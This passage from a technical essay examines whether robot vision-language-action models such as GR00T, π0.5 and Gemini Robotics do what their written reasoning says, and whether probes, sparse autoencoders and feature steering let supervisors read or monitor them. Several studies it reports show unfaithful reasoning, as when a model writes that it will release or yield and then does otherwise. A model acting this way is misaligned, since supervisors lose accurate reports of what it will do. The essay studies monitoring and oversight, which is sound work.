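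The technical description of N1.7 is less suggestive of text. According to NVIDIA (2026), the VLM breaks down tasks, reasons over several steps and passes "high-level action tokens" to the action module. These tokens are almost certainly features rather than pieces of words, as engineers also use "token" for any position in a transformer's sequence. The only output the article lists is continuous numbers for the robot's joints. In its sample code, the call for an action returns the action and an item called "info", whose contents the article doesn't describe.

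The VLM may well represent something like "first the apple, then the shelf" in its features. Gemini Robotics 1.5 can write such steps out before it moves, but a supervisor of an N1.7 robot sees only the instruction and the movement that follows.

### A description that the movement never used

The VLM in GR00T N1.5 came from a model that generates text, and robot training didn't alter it. NVIDIA tested how well it could draw a box around an object described in a phrase. An engineer could therefore attach the usual output layer, show the VLM the camera picture and ask what the robot is about to do. The output might be, "The robot will pick up the apple with its right hand."

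The answer and the movement come from separate calculations:

text = VLM(images, question)

movement = action module(features of images and instruction, joint readings, noise)

The text doesn't appear in the second line, so changing "apple" to "pear" in the answer wouldn't affect the arm. The first line doesn't include the weights of the action module, which selects the hand and path.

Two robots could have the same frozen VLM but action modules trained by different companies, one on left-hand demonstrations and the other on right-hand ones. Given the same picture, the same question about which hand the robot will use, and the same random seed, the two VLMs would write the same answer. If that answer were the right hand, it would be wrong about the robot trained on left-hand demonstrations.

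The VLM also doesn't receive two of the action module's inputs, the joint readings and the starting noise. Without the joint readings, its answer might leave out a hand that is outside the camera's view. The starting noise can determine which of two equally good paths the robot takes to the apple.

Training can't have corrected these mistakes, because in N1.5 errors in the robot's movement never changed the VLM's weights, and nothing penalized the VLM for misdescribing what the arm did. Its answer may still be right most of the time, as a person's guess would be if they had heard the instruction and could see the table. But because the answer is a prediction from the instruction and the scene, it would be least reliable when the robot did something unusual, which is when a supervisor would most want to read it.

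In GR00T N1, robot training changed the image encoder that feeds the frozen language model, so the text might be less accurate than the original Eagle-2's. In N1.6, training adjusted the top four layers for movement, which could garble any text written from them. In both versions, the text would still have no effect on the arm.

An engineer could connect the VLM's words to the robot's movement by feeding them back in. The VLM would first write "pick up the apple", then use that sentence in place of the original instruction when computing features for the action module. GR00T N1.5 would then work much like π0.5, but it would need extra passes to write each token. The sentence would become an instruction for the movement rather than a guess about it, though whether the arm followed it would still need testing.

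### Putting a planner on top

N1.7 takes its instruction from the user's program, along with the camera images and joint readings. The program can get that instruction from a person or from any separate VLM that writes text. The VLM might turn a request to tidy the kitchen into "pick up the apple", and the program could log or block that instruction before GR00T received it.

The readable output is then above GR00T, in the messages between the planner and the user's program, as with Gemini Robotics-ER. Everything below those messages is still numerical. Because N1.6 had trouble with unfamiliar instructions, the planner would need to use wording close to what GR00T had learned to follow.

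NVIDIA presented such an arrangement with GR00T 2 on November 9, 2026. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, writes that AI agents can call the model through a programming interface, run its skills in sequence and recover from errors. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, writes that a reasoning model plans the task and checks progress, while GR00T 2 handles movements such as grasping a part and inserting it. If a part falls, the reasoning model can call other tools to deal with the problem before assembly continues.

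In a test with three kinds of toy, robots using GR00T 2 alone completed 71 to 84 of 100 assemblies of each kind. With the reasoning model added, they completed 97 or 98. As with Google DeepMind's planner, the better results give a manufacturer a practical reason to keep the reasoning model and any instructions it writes.

General-purpose models can now control robots without relying on GR00T, but slowly. 易 reports an NVIDIA study from October in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through an agent program, succeeded at 74.8% of the tasks in a simulated benchmark. It took an average of 18.56 seconds to work out each action, which would give a supervisor plenty of time to read its intention if it wrote that down first. GR00T 2 Turbo, a lighter version that runs on a humanoid's own computer, takes about 0.124 seconds, roughly 1/150 as long.

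### GR00T 2 predicts pictures

GR00T 2 departs from the earlier design more than any of the N1 updates did. It is a world action model, a network that predicts how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. NVIDIA had previewed a model of this type as GR00T N2 and said it was based on its DreamZero research. According to 易, GR00T 2 uses a single diffusion transformer to predict future video frames and robot actions together. For example, as a robot pushes a part into a slot, the model predicts both the path of the arm and what happens when the part touches the slot.

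N1.5 already contained a weaker form of this idea. Its additional training objective taught the model to match numerical features of a future view, but the model didn't generate a picture from them that a person could watch, as they could with GR00T 2's frames.

NVIDIA has the model predict video so that it can learn from ordinary recordings of people, which show how scenes change but contain no robot commands. GR00T 2's training included about 403,000 hours of first-person video, compared with 23,500 hours of people operating robots remotely.

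Like the goal pictures in π0.7, the frames don't count as a readable intermediate. π0.7's pictures were an input to the movement model, whereas GR00T 2 produces the frames and the movement side by side. The two could match because they share most of a calculation, or differ if the model predicts one of them badly. Neither account of the launch mentions whether a working robot generates the full pictures or whether an operator can see them.

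### What open weights allow

With a closed system, an outsider can change the instruction and watch the robot. With GR00T N1's weights, a researcher can also change what happens in between. The many separate vectors make some quite precise experiments possible:

1. Put an apple and a pear on the table, give the instruction to pick up the apple, and save all the vectors.
2. Keep the scene the same and change "apple" to "pear" in the instruction.
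3. Before the action module runs, replace only the vectors at the word positions with the saved ones. Leave the 64 image vectors alone.
4. Use the same joint readings and starting noise both times.

If the hand goes to the apple despite the new instruction, the word vectors determined its choice. If it goes to the pear, the image vectors may have carried the instruction, which is possible only if image positions in the language model can draw on the text. If it goes to the same fruit whatever the instruction and vectors, the action module is not using the words, as N1's fruit score suggests was often the case. Without the fixed noise, the hand might switch fruit by chance, and a customer who can only send requests to a finished product usually can't control the noise.

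Researchers can do this work without much computing power. The download page for the first version, NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1-2B*, lists 2.19 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *GR00T N1* reports fine-tuning the action module on a single workstation graphics processor. Researchers could add a stage that writes subtasks, as volunteers did with the public version of π0.5.

Every fine-tuned copy of N1.5 that keeps the VLM frozen computes the same VLM features from the same inputs, so one tool for decoding those features could work for all of them. The decoder would show what information the VLM makes available, but each copy's action module might use a different part of it. A decoder built for N1.6 would probably need retraining for N1.7 because the VLM is different, although NVIDIA describes the upgrade as "a drop-in swap" for users' existing settings.

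Public weights also don't guarantee that anybody has inspected the model running on a particular factory's robot. NVIDIA released N1.7 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets companies modify the model and use it commercially without publishing their changes, so an outside researcher could study the original and never see the modified version.

In November, outsiders had even less to work with for GR00T 2. Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, reported on November 18 that the weights would be released in December and that NVIDIA had not yet announced a license. On December 1, NVIDIA again described the model as open. Once researchers have the weights, they can check whether the robot's hand reaches for the same object as the hand in the predicted video.

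## Whether the written words determine the movement

π0.5's subtasks and Gemini Robotics 1.5's thinking traces are both inputs to the movement, but an input can have very little effect. The part that produces the movement also receives camera images. If the scene suggests a familiar action, the robot may carry it out whatever the text.

A robot's written text can fail to warn of danger in two ways. The robot may not do what it wrote, as when it writes "pick up the plate" but reaches for the knife. Or it may do what it wrote, but the text leaves out the dangerous part. Suppose π0.5 writes "put the knife in the drawer" while someone is resting a hand on the counter. The arm puts the knife in the drawer as written, but on the way it carries the blade within a centimeter of the person's fingers, and the text didn't describe that path.

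Making the arm follow the text more reliably would prevent only the dangerous movements that depart from the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 dangerous movements, the text names the danger in 30, the arm departs from harmless text in 20, and in the other 50 the arm follows harmless text but takes a dangerous path that the text doesn't mention. A perfect reader of the text could prevent the first 30. An arm that always followed the text would eliminate the 20 departures but leave the last 50. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a content filter can't correct an unsafe physical action after it has happened.

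### Why agreement isn't enough

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action, so written reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

Written as a probability, the test that changes the text and keeps the images the same is:

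p(a | do(z = z′), o)

Here a is the action, o the observation and z the text. The "do" means that the experimenter replaces the model's text with z′. In Foutter and colleagues' example, changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" should make a car turn right. If the car stays in its lane, the images are determining its movement.

They also show that a faithful model's text will always agree with its actions, while an unfaithful model's text may agree with them too.

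### Five objects on a kitchen counter

Black and colleagues tested whether π0.5 took the object a person named, in two kitchens outside its training data. In one set-up, the robot had to put one of five objects in a drawer: tongs, a wooden serving spoon, a can opener, scissors or a small mustard. All five were there each time, and the named one was farther away than the rest. A robot choosing at random would be right 20% of the time, and one that always took the nearest object would never be right.

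π0.5 chose correctly slightly more often than an intermediate version called π0-FAST+Flow, and much more often than the older π0. The intermediate version had learned movements as FAST tokens, as π0.5 did, but had no training on web data or subtasks. Most of the improvement over π0 therefore came without any subtask training, and Black and colleagues credit the token training.

The robot also had to choose among objects from categories it had never trained on: a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles. Leaving out the web data made it significantly worse at choosing among them.

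This test changed the person's request without directly changing the subtask. Its score counts two different failures as the same error. After a request for scissors, π0.5 could generate "pick up the scissors" but take the tongs, so the movement would not match the words. It could also generate "pick up the tongs", a mistake a reader could have caught.

### Taking the instruction away

Most independent tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups. In the Goal group, all ten tasks share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. In the Spatial, Object and Long groups, the robot can infer much more about the task from the layout.

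In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, another openly available VLA, with the instruction deleted and everything else unchanged.

| Model | Success with instruction | Success without, all groups | Success without, Goal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |

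π0.5 completed about half the tasks without being told what they were. A high success rate on LIBERO is therefore poor evidence that a robot follows language. *Stable Language Guidance* found much the same for π0 when it replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something": *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 26.25% success overall and 2.2% in the Goal group.

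Fang and colleagues then gave the robots a different task that was possible in the same scene. π0.5 usually went to the object from the original training task, which it touched in 65.6% of trials, compared with 30.8% for the object in the new instruction. It completed the old task in 60.9% of trials and the new one in 13.2%.

The robot could often find the named object when the familiar target was absent. In the spatial tasks, removing the familiar target raised π0.5's rate of contact with the named object from 39.3% to 68.5%. The robot seems to have been reaching for the familiar target when it was present.

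An earlier study found similar results for other models. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including π0 but not π0.5. When they changed the target from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, for example, success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 15.6 percentage points. Fei and colleagues conclude that the model was hardly using the words, so the small drop does not show that it understood them.

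*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports 21,350 simulated runs of OpenVLA-OFT. The model followed a swapped instruction when the instruction was the only clue to the task, but did not follow it when the layout predicted the task. A robot that has put plates in the same sink for a year is closer to the second case, so "pick up the knife" might do little to redirect it.

These results may understate how responsive robots are to language elsewhere. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* cautions that LIBERO's instructions are short and formulaic, and that its restricted scenes can make up for unclear wording. That study altered the instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and found that language influences the action. However, it compared every result with the original demonstration, so it can't show whether a changed instruction moved the arm in the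 right direction. NVIDIA's fruit test measured that for N1 and N1.5, and only N1.5 did better than chance.

Fang and colleagues also tried a way to strengthen the words. The robot computes its movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

a₀ is the movement without the instruction, a₁ the movement with it, and ω the amount of exaggeration. If a target position is 0.20 without the instruction and 0.30 with it, ω = 1.5 gives 0.35. This raised π0.5's contact with the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, or to 46.3% when a separately trained model without language supplied a₀. Even then, the hand missed the named object in more than half the trials.

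### Editing the text that the robot wrote

DeepThinkVLA gives a more direct test. This research model is built on PaliGemma, as π0.5 is, and writes a few sentences of reasoning before each chunk of ten actions. The original instruction remains in the model's input when it generates the actions, as it appears to in Gemini Robotics 1.5.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), Trinh, Azam and colleagues swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For instance, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran each combination 600 times on LIBERO's Goal tasks and scored the robot on the original task.

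| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Reasoning from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The instruction is equally wrong in the last two rows, and only the reasoning differs. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points and improved results on all ten tasks, so the written words clearly affected the robot's movement.

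The written words didn't fully control the movement, though. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but the gap was 38. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the arm, or its conflict with the correct reasoning may have disrupted the movement. In the second row, success stayed at 76.5% even though the reasoning named the wrong objects throughout, so a person reading it would often have expected the wrong movement.

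*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result for the same model. The researchers took every passage in which the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, then measured how the gripper's fingers moved during the next action chunk. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the remaining 76.1%, they moved no more than two millimeters.

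Some of those motionless cases may be harmless, since the model could write "grasp the bowl" while the hand was still on its way. Movements that contradicted the text are harder to explain this way. When the text called for a release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in 8.7%.

Karnik and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in 100 simulated runs. The robot succeeded in 86% with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish, and 91% with either no text or text that reversed the stated action, such as "release" for "grasp". None of these differences was statistically significant. The edits changed the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the affected chunks, but not in a direction that matched the new words.

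The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Trinh and colleagues found that swapping names in the reasoning lowered the success rate by 19.3 points on the Goal tasks in an earlier set of runs, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other task groups, where the scene reveals more of the task. A hundred runs are too few to detect a drop that small. When Karnik and colleagues changed which objects the reasoning named, the robot succeeded in 87% of their runs, which is consistent with a small drop or none.

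A larger experiment by Karnik and colleagues is discouraging for a supervisor who wants to correct the robot as well as stop it. They used a second network to steer the reasoning towards correct statements. Claims about whether the robot was holding something went from 69.3% to 90.2% accurate, but the success rate over 1,509 runs barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. The new text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

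### Cars that write before they steer

The same method worked better on Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short justification before it plots a path. In one scene, the model wrote that it would accelerate because the light for going straight was green, but the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues replaced that justification with a sentence about stopping for the arrow, the planned path slowed the car to a stop.

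In 300 difficult simulated scenes, steering the text lowered the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. The driving model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the change in the text. Across all 888 scenes, the reduction was about one percentage point and was not statistically significant.

Foutter and colleagues tested the same model, Alpamayo 1.5, on rarer hazards. They used an image generator to add dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 road scenes. The model's text was appropriate in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both were appropriate, and the path followed from the text, in only 4.6%. In one scene it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

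The images were artificial and another AI model judged the answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, the text can affect driving on average yet be unreliable in the scenes where someone most needs a warning.

Developers can train a model's text and movement to agree more closely. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model when its description of the scene, its reasons and its path were consistent. On German roads, 61.4% of its answers were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths, but its path error was about 4% higher. By their own argument, better agreement doesn't prove that the text controls the path.

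### Checking the movement against the words

A robot could also check its planned movements against its text before carrying them out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a check in *Do What You Say* for a version of π0 they had trained to write plans. On familiar tasks, the model's plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movement. For example, the robot could plan to pick up the soup but pick up the cream cheese instead.

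Their check has three steps:

1. The model writes the next step and generates ten possible movements for it.
2. A simulator predicts where each one would lead.
3. GPT-4o compares the predicted final picture with the written step, and the robot carries out the first movement that passes.

Generating several candidates helps because a model that usually fails may occasionally succeed. If each movement had an independent 30% chance of matching the text, at least one of ten would match 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The check raised success by up to 15 points on new combinations of familiar tasks. With a different camera angle and background, the robot succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 points above the next-best method.

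A real kitchen has no ready-made simulator, so the robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of the room. GR00T 2 already predicts video along with its movements, and a checker could compare that video with the instruction. However, an error in the model might affect both the video and the movement. GPT-4o also misjudged fine contact between gripper and object. If all ten candidates were bad, the check could only reject them.

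The check was also designed to detect mismatch. GPT-4o received a picture from the start of the task and a predicted picture of the end, but none from in between. If the robot carried a knife past someone's fingers while putting it in a drawer, the final picture would show the knife in the drawer, and the check would approve the movement.

### Does a separate planner solve the problem?

One could argue that DeepThinkVLA is a poor comparison for π0.5 and Google DeepMind's system. DeepThinkVLA's movement depends on both the instruction and the reasoning, which can compete. In π0.5, the movement stage receives the subtask in place of the request. Google DeepMind's VLA receives the planner's instruction but not the user's original words. On this view, the design of these two systems guarantees that the written step matters.

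This has some merit, because removing the request leaves one fewer input besides the written step that could affect the movement. A planner can also turn unusual wording into phrases that the movement model was trained on. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a design in which the planner handles rephrased requests, so the changes in wording never reach the action expert. Physical Intelligence's comparison of planners adds some direct evidence. GPT-4 and the human expert could send only words to π0.5's movement stage, and its performance changed depending on who wrote them.

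Written commands can determine a robot's movement almost completely when the controller is scripted. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes planners that direct such a controller in simulation. A program translates each command into a movement, and the controller carries it out almost perfectly. The full system succeeded about 95% of the time, but removing parts of the planning system could reduce success to nearly zero. The robot depends on the planner's commands because it has no learned behavior to use in their place.

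A VLA does have such habits, and it still receives the camera images. In an example from *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), every time a separate planner wrote "grasp the screw", the movement model failed to recognize the screw and grasped some other object. The plan in the log would have been correct each time. The paper's solution was to let the planner use other kinds of command, such as "move up and left", when the name of an object didn't work.

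Fang and colleagues' results also suggest that a written subtask doesn't guarantee the movement. In their trials, π0.5 received only one text, the instruction, yet its hand went to the familiar object about twice as often as to the named one. They used a version adapted to LIBERO, and the public π0.5 weights don't write subtasks. But their instruction entered the model where a subtask would have gone, so camera images could override a written subtask in the same way, even though the design prevents the request from doing so.

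π0.5 still lacks the direct test, which is to replace a subtask that the full model has written, such as "pick up plate", with another one and see whether the hand changes direction. None of the outside studies described here did this, and none of them tested Helix or Gemini Robotics 1.5.

Even if the arm followed every subtask, the person at the counter would still be at risk from the knife. A planner that could see the counter might first write "wait until the hand has moved", but this would protect the person only if the planner detected the hand in time and the movement model had learned to wait.

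## Whether hidden features can be read from outside

A robot that produces no text still computes where its hand will go. When a new instruction makes GR00T N1 reach for a pear instead of an apple, the features passed to its action module must also have changed. Researchers look for such differences with probes, sparse autoencoders and vocabulary projection, which are borrowed from work on language models.

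### Training a probe

A probe is a small formula or classifier that estimates one chosen quantity from a network's features. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained probes on OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. Training one takes four steps:

1. Choose a quantity, such as the height of the gripper, and collect recordings in which its value is known.
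2. Run the images, instructions and robot readings through the VLA, and save the features at one layer.
3. Average those features over all positions in the sequence, which leaves one vector x for each moment.
4. Find the weights W and offset b that bring W·x + b as close as possible to the known values.

Suppose x had only three numbers, (0.2, 0.5, −0.1), and training had produced W = (10, 40, 20) and b = 5. The probe would estimate a height of 2 + 20 − 2 + 5 = 25 centimeters.

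Researchers deliberately keep the probe simple. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) explains that a more powerful probe could solve the problem by itself, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of what the network had already computed.

Buurmeijer and colleagues could generally recover the robot's state more accurately than its actions. That is unsurprising for π0.5, which receives its joint angles as input. A probe that finds the arm's position may only be reading back that input. A person standing beside the arm needs to know its next action, which is harder to recover.

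### Splitting features with a sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the features into thousands of parts without using labels, and researchers then work out what each part corresponds to. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 of them on five VLAs, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. In π0.5's action expert, where each position has a vector h of 1,024 numbers, the calculation is

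z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Wᵀz + b

The matrix W expands the vector to four or eight times its length. TopK keeps the 64 largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The second line uses the same matrix to rebuild the original vector from those 64, and training adjusts W and b to make the copy ĥ more accurate. Because so few parts are active at once, each tends to specialize.

Grant and colleagues named each feature by comparing how active it was in tasks that involved a concept and tasks that did not. They identified 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies a similar autoencoder to world action models, the family that GR00T 2 belongs to.

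Some features are of little use for prediction because they are tied to individual training episodes. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) found such features alongside others that corresponded to basic motions and to meanings. It also reports that fine-tuning on a small dataset increased this memorization. A factory that adapts a model with a few dozen demonstrations could therefore end up with more features that describe its recordings and fewer that apply to a new situation.

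An accurate copy can also lose information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's 50 movement positions before training the autoencoder, and the copy still captured more than 95% of the variation. But when the robot ran on the copied features, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

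For a known hazard, a probe is probably a better place to start than an autoencoder. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which autoencoder features did not consistently outperform simple linear methods.

### Projecting onto the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection comes closest to turning the numbers into words. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied it to the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, which adds up a fixed set of vectors:

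output = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₘ(x)wₘ

The vectors w₁ to wₘ are the same for every input, and only their strengths, f₁(x) to fₘ(x), change. Each vector has the dimension that the language model's output layer expects, so a researcher can feed it into that layer and list the highest-scoring tokens. One vector in PaliGemma gave "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

Häon and colleagues counted a vector as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. They found patterns about as often in π0 as in the original PaliGemma, although robot training had rewarded π0 only for its movements. Fewer than a quarter of the units they studied had switched to predicting actions.

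Projection gives lists of related words, with no grammar to connect them. If the vectors for "slow" and "cup" are both active, the robot might be about to move a cup slowly, or it might be moving slowly around one. Projection also works only on the VLM, because π0.5's action expert has no output layer for words.

### Changing the features and watching the arm

A VLA can encode information that doesn't affect the robot's movements. Grant and colleagues' probes were more than 99% accurate at identifying which type of prompt a VLA had received. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials. Finding out whether a feature affects behavior requires changing it and observing what the robot does.

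Häon and colleagues fixed the strengths of a small group of vectors, for either "fast" or "slow", at a high value while OpenVLA carried out ten long simulated tasks. The robot's hand moved on average 27.73% farther with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group.

Two further tasks used a real arm and π0-FAST, fine-tuned on demonstrations that varied in height and speed. In one, the arm put a toy penguin in a basket, and the "low" group produced the lowest paths. In the other, which involved a toy seal and a plate, the "slow" group produced the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" groups had little effect. In the speed test, the arm performed only the unadjusted movements, so the slowing appeared only in the network's outputs.

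Buurmeijer and colleagues used a probe to calculate the smallest change that would keep a quantity within a limit. In the example above, the probe read 25 centimeters. If the limit were 20, the change would be

u = (20 − 25) × W / ‖W‖² = (−0.024, −0.095, −0.048)

and the probe would then read 20. Below the limit, the method changes nothing. In simulation and on a real arm, it made π0.5 keep to such limits more often while still doing its tasks, for about 1% more computing time. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead adjusts the strength of the change at every step, much as a thermostat adjusts a heater.

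Grant and colleagues replaced whole sets of features. They recorded two late layers of π0.5's action expert during one task, then inserted the recording while the robot was given a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. Random features of the same size had no such effect. The effect was weaker in GR00T N1.5, at 57.0% when they compared the robot's commands and 6.7% when they compared the velocity of its hand.

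When the robot received no instruction, editing the VLM's features at the word positions restored its choice of goal in four of the five VLAs, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, but random edits did not.

These experiments are the best argument for reading features instead of text. In Karnik and colleagues' study of DeepThinkVLA, reversing the written action did not significantly change the robot's success, whereas the features in these experiments redirected the whole arm. The features might also hold details that a written subtask leaves out, such as the path a knife takes to the drawer.

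### From a correlation to a prediction

Grant and colleagues repeated the replacement on a real arm that they had trained to put a plush toy in a bowl and to stack blocks. When told to stack the blocks but given features from the toy task, the arm went for the toy in 18 of 26 trials. When told to put the toy in the bowl but given features from the stacking task, it switched tasks in all 26.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on nothing. Those features specified a place, though a researcher might reasonably have labeled them "pick up the toy". The toy and the place had always appeared together during recording, so no correlation could have separated them.

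Researchers who want a probe to predict what the robot will do need labels for what happens next, and they have to test the probe in scenes where the usual correlations no longer hold. Buurmeijer and colleagues note that early in a task, the features may not yet distinguish which grasp the robot will use. Grant and colleagues identified π0.5's goal correctly 76.4% of the time from the VLM's features and 62.6% of the time from the action expert's.

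Rare events make prediction harder still. Suppose a probe detects 95% of the times a robot is about to grasp a knife and gives a false alarm on 5% of other grasps (both figures are invented). If 100 of 10,000 grasps involve a knife, the probe will give 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only about one alarm in six will be correct, so people in the kitchen may soon stop paying attention.

### Predicting failure

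Failure is easier to read from hidden features because the probe only has to distinguish it from success. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that takes the final-layer features of OpenVLA, π0 or π0-FAST as input. The network is trained on recorded runs, each labeled only as a success or a failure. As the robot performs a task, the network updates a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold based on successful runs.

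On simulated tasks it had not trained on, the better version of the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A test on a real arm covered 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The detector raised alarms when the arm froze or an object slipped from the gripper. It adds less than a millisecond to each cycle.

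*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a newer probe that also classifies the type of failure. At the first alarm, its classification was correct in 41.0% of cases on familiar simulated tasks and 27.2% on new ones. On the new tasks, the correct type was among its top three in 65.9% of cases. A supervisor alerted by the probe would often not know which type of failure was occurring.

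*Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses linear probes to monitor π0.5 while it runs. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) also looks for progress in a VLA's features. Such a probe could give users of an open model something like the completion percentage that Helix outputs.

All these monitors track whether the robot is succeeding at its task. Like GPT-4o's check on the final picture, they would probably miss a knife passing close to somebody's fingers on its way to the drawer. To catch that, developers would also have to collect and label examples of near misses.

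### Who can use these methods

| Method | What a researcher needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Features saved while the model runs, with labels | An estimate of one chosen quantity |
| Sparse autoencoder | A very large set of saved features, and labels to name the parts | A list of active parts, some of them named |
| Vocabulary projection | The model's weights, including its output layer for words | Words associated with each vector |
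| Changing features | The ability to alter features while the model runs | A change in the movement |

Outsiders can do all of this with GR00T N1, its N1.5 to N1.7 updates, and the released π0.5, because their weights are public. Only Figure can access Helix's weights and vector, so outsiders can't study it this way. Figure's engineers could train a probe by labeling each vector with the object the hand picks up next.

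*ActProbe* (2026) predicts failure from the action chunks alone, so it could work with a closed model if customers receive those chunks. It also argues that internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behavior, which makes it harder for a small probe trained on them to work on new tasks.

Findings don't carry over reliably between models either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compares two ways of finding which layers of an action module respond to the instruction. The slower method alters the instruction, then restores the original features one layer at a time. The faster one estimates the same effects from gradients. The two methods' results correlated at 0.946 on GR00T N1.7 but at 0.089, or almost not at all, on π0.5, so checking the faster method only on GR00T would have missed its failure on π0.5. Averaging over positions before training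 an autoencoder, which ruined π0.5's performance, did no harm to GR00T N1.5 in Grant and colleagues' tests.

Häon and colleagues found that a single vector's meaning can change between models and tasks, and that a group labeled "slow" can include both careful movement and being stuck. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that checking for such problems takes many robot runs. Grant and colleagues used more than 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated, and about 10,000 hours of computing on data-center graphics processors.

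Almost anyone can read "pick up the knife", but interpreting a list of 64 active features takes an expert. The expert could connect a well-tested probe to a warning light that anyone in the kitchen would understand, then retest the probe each time the developer updated the robot.

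## Which developers' safety claims rest on readable output

A developer that links a robot's written reasoning to safety could be making one of three claims. The first is that people can read the text and stop the robot before it picks up a knife, which a trial with human supervisors would test. The second is that writing out its reasoning first improves the model's decisions, even if nobody reads it, which can be tested by comparing its decisions with the reasoning switched on and off. The third is that a planner that outputs text scored well on a safety test, which is evidence of good judgement but doesn't show that reading its text helps anyone. Force limits and emergency stops work without readable text.

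Google DeepMind's safety material contains claims of all these types. Physical Intelligence argues for π0.5's subtasks on other grounds. Figure and NVIDIA can't base safety claims on text from Helix or GR00T N1, because neither model writes any before the robot moves.

### Google DeepMind on written reasoning

The Gemini Robotics 1.5 report states that visible thinking traces improve trust and "the safety of robot operations". Its evidence is qualitative. Readers can see that the printed traces match pictures of the robot, as with Apollo and the white bag, but this doesn't show how many dangerous movements a supervisor would prevent by reading the traces.

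A company could measure this by having two groups of people supervise the same robot, one with the live text and one without. Suppose each group supervised 100 runs, and the company planted a hazard, such as a knife, in 20 of them. If the group with the text stopped 15 of those 20 runs and the other group stopped 14, the text would have helped very little, probably because most people could already see the gripper heading for the knife. The text could even do harm if people watched the screen instead of the arm.

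Google DeepMind says on its responsible robotics web page, under the heading "Thinking improves safety", that thinking helps Gemini Robotics 1.5 act appropriately around people and makes its decisions "more transparent in natural language". Either claim could be true without the other. Reasoning first might help a robot avoid a child's hand more often even if nobody sees the reasoning text, and a robot might describe its plan perfectly without being any safer.

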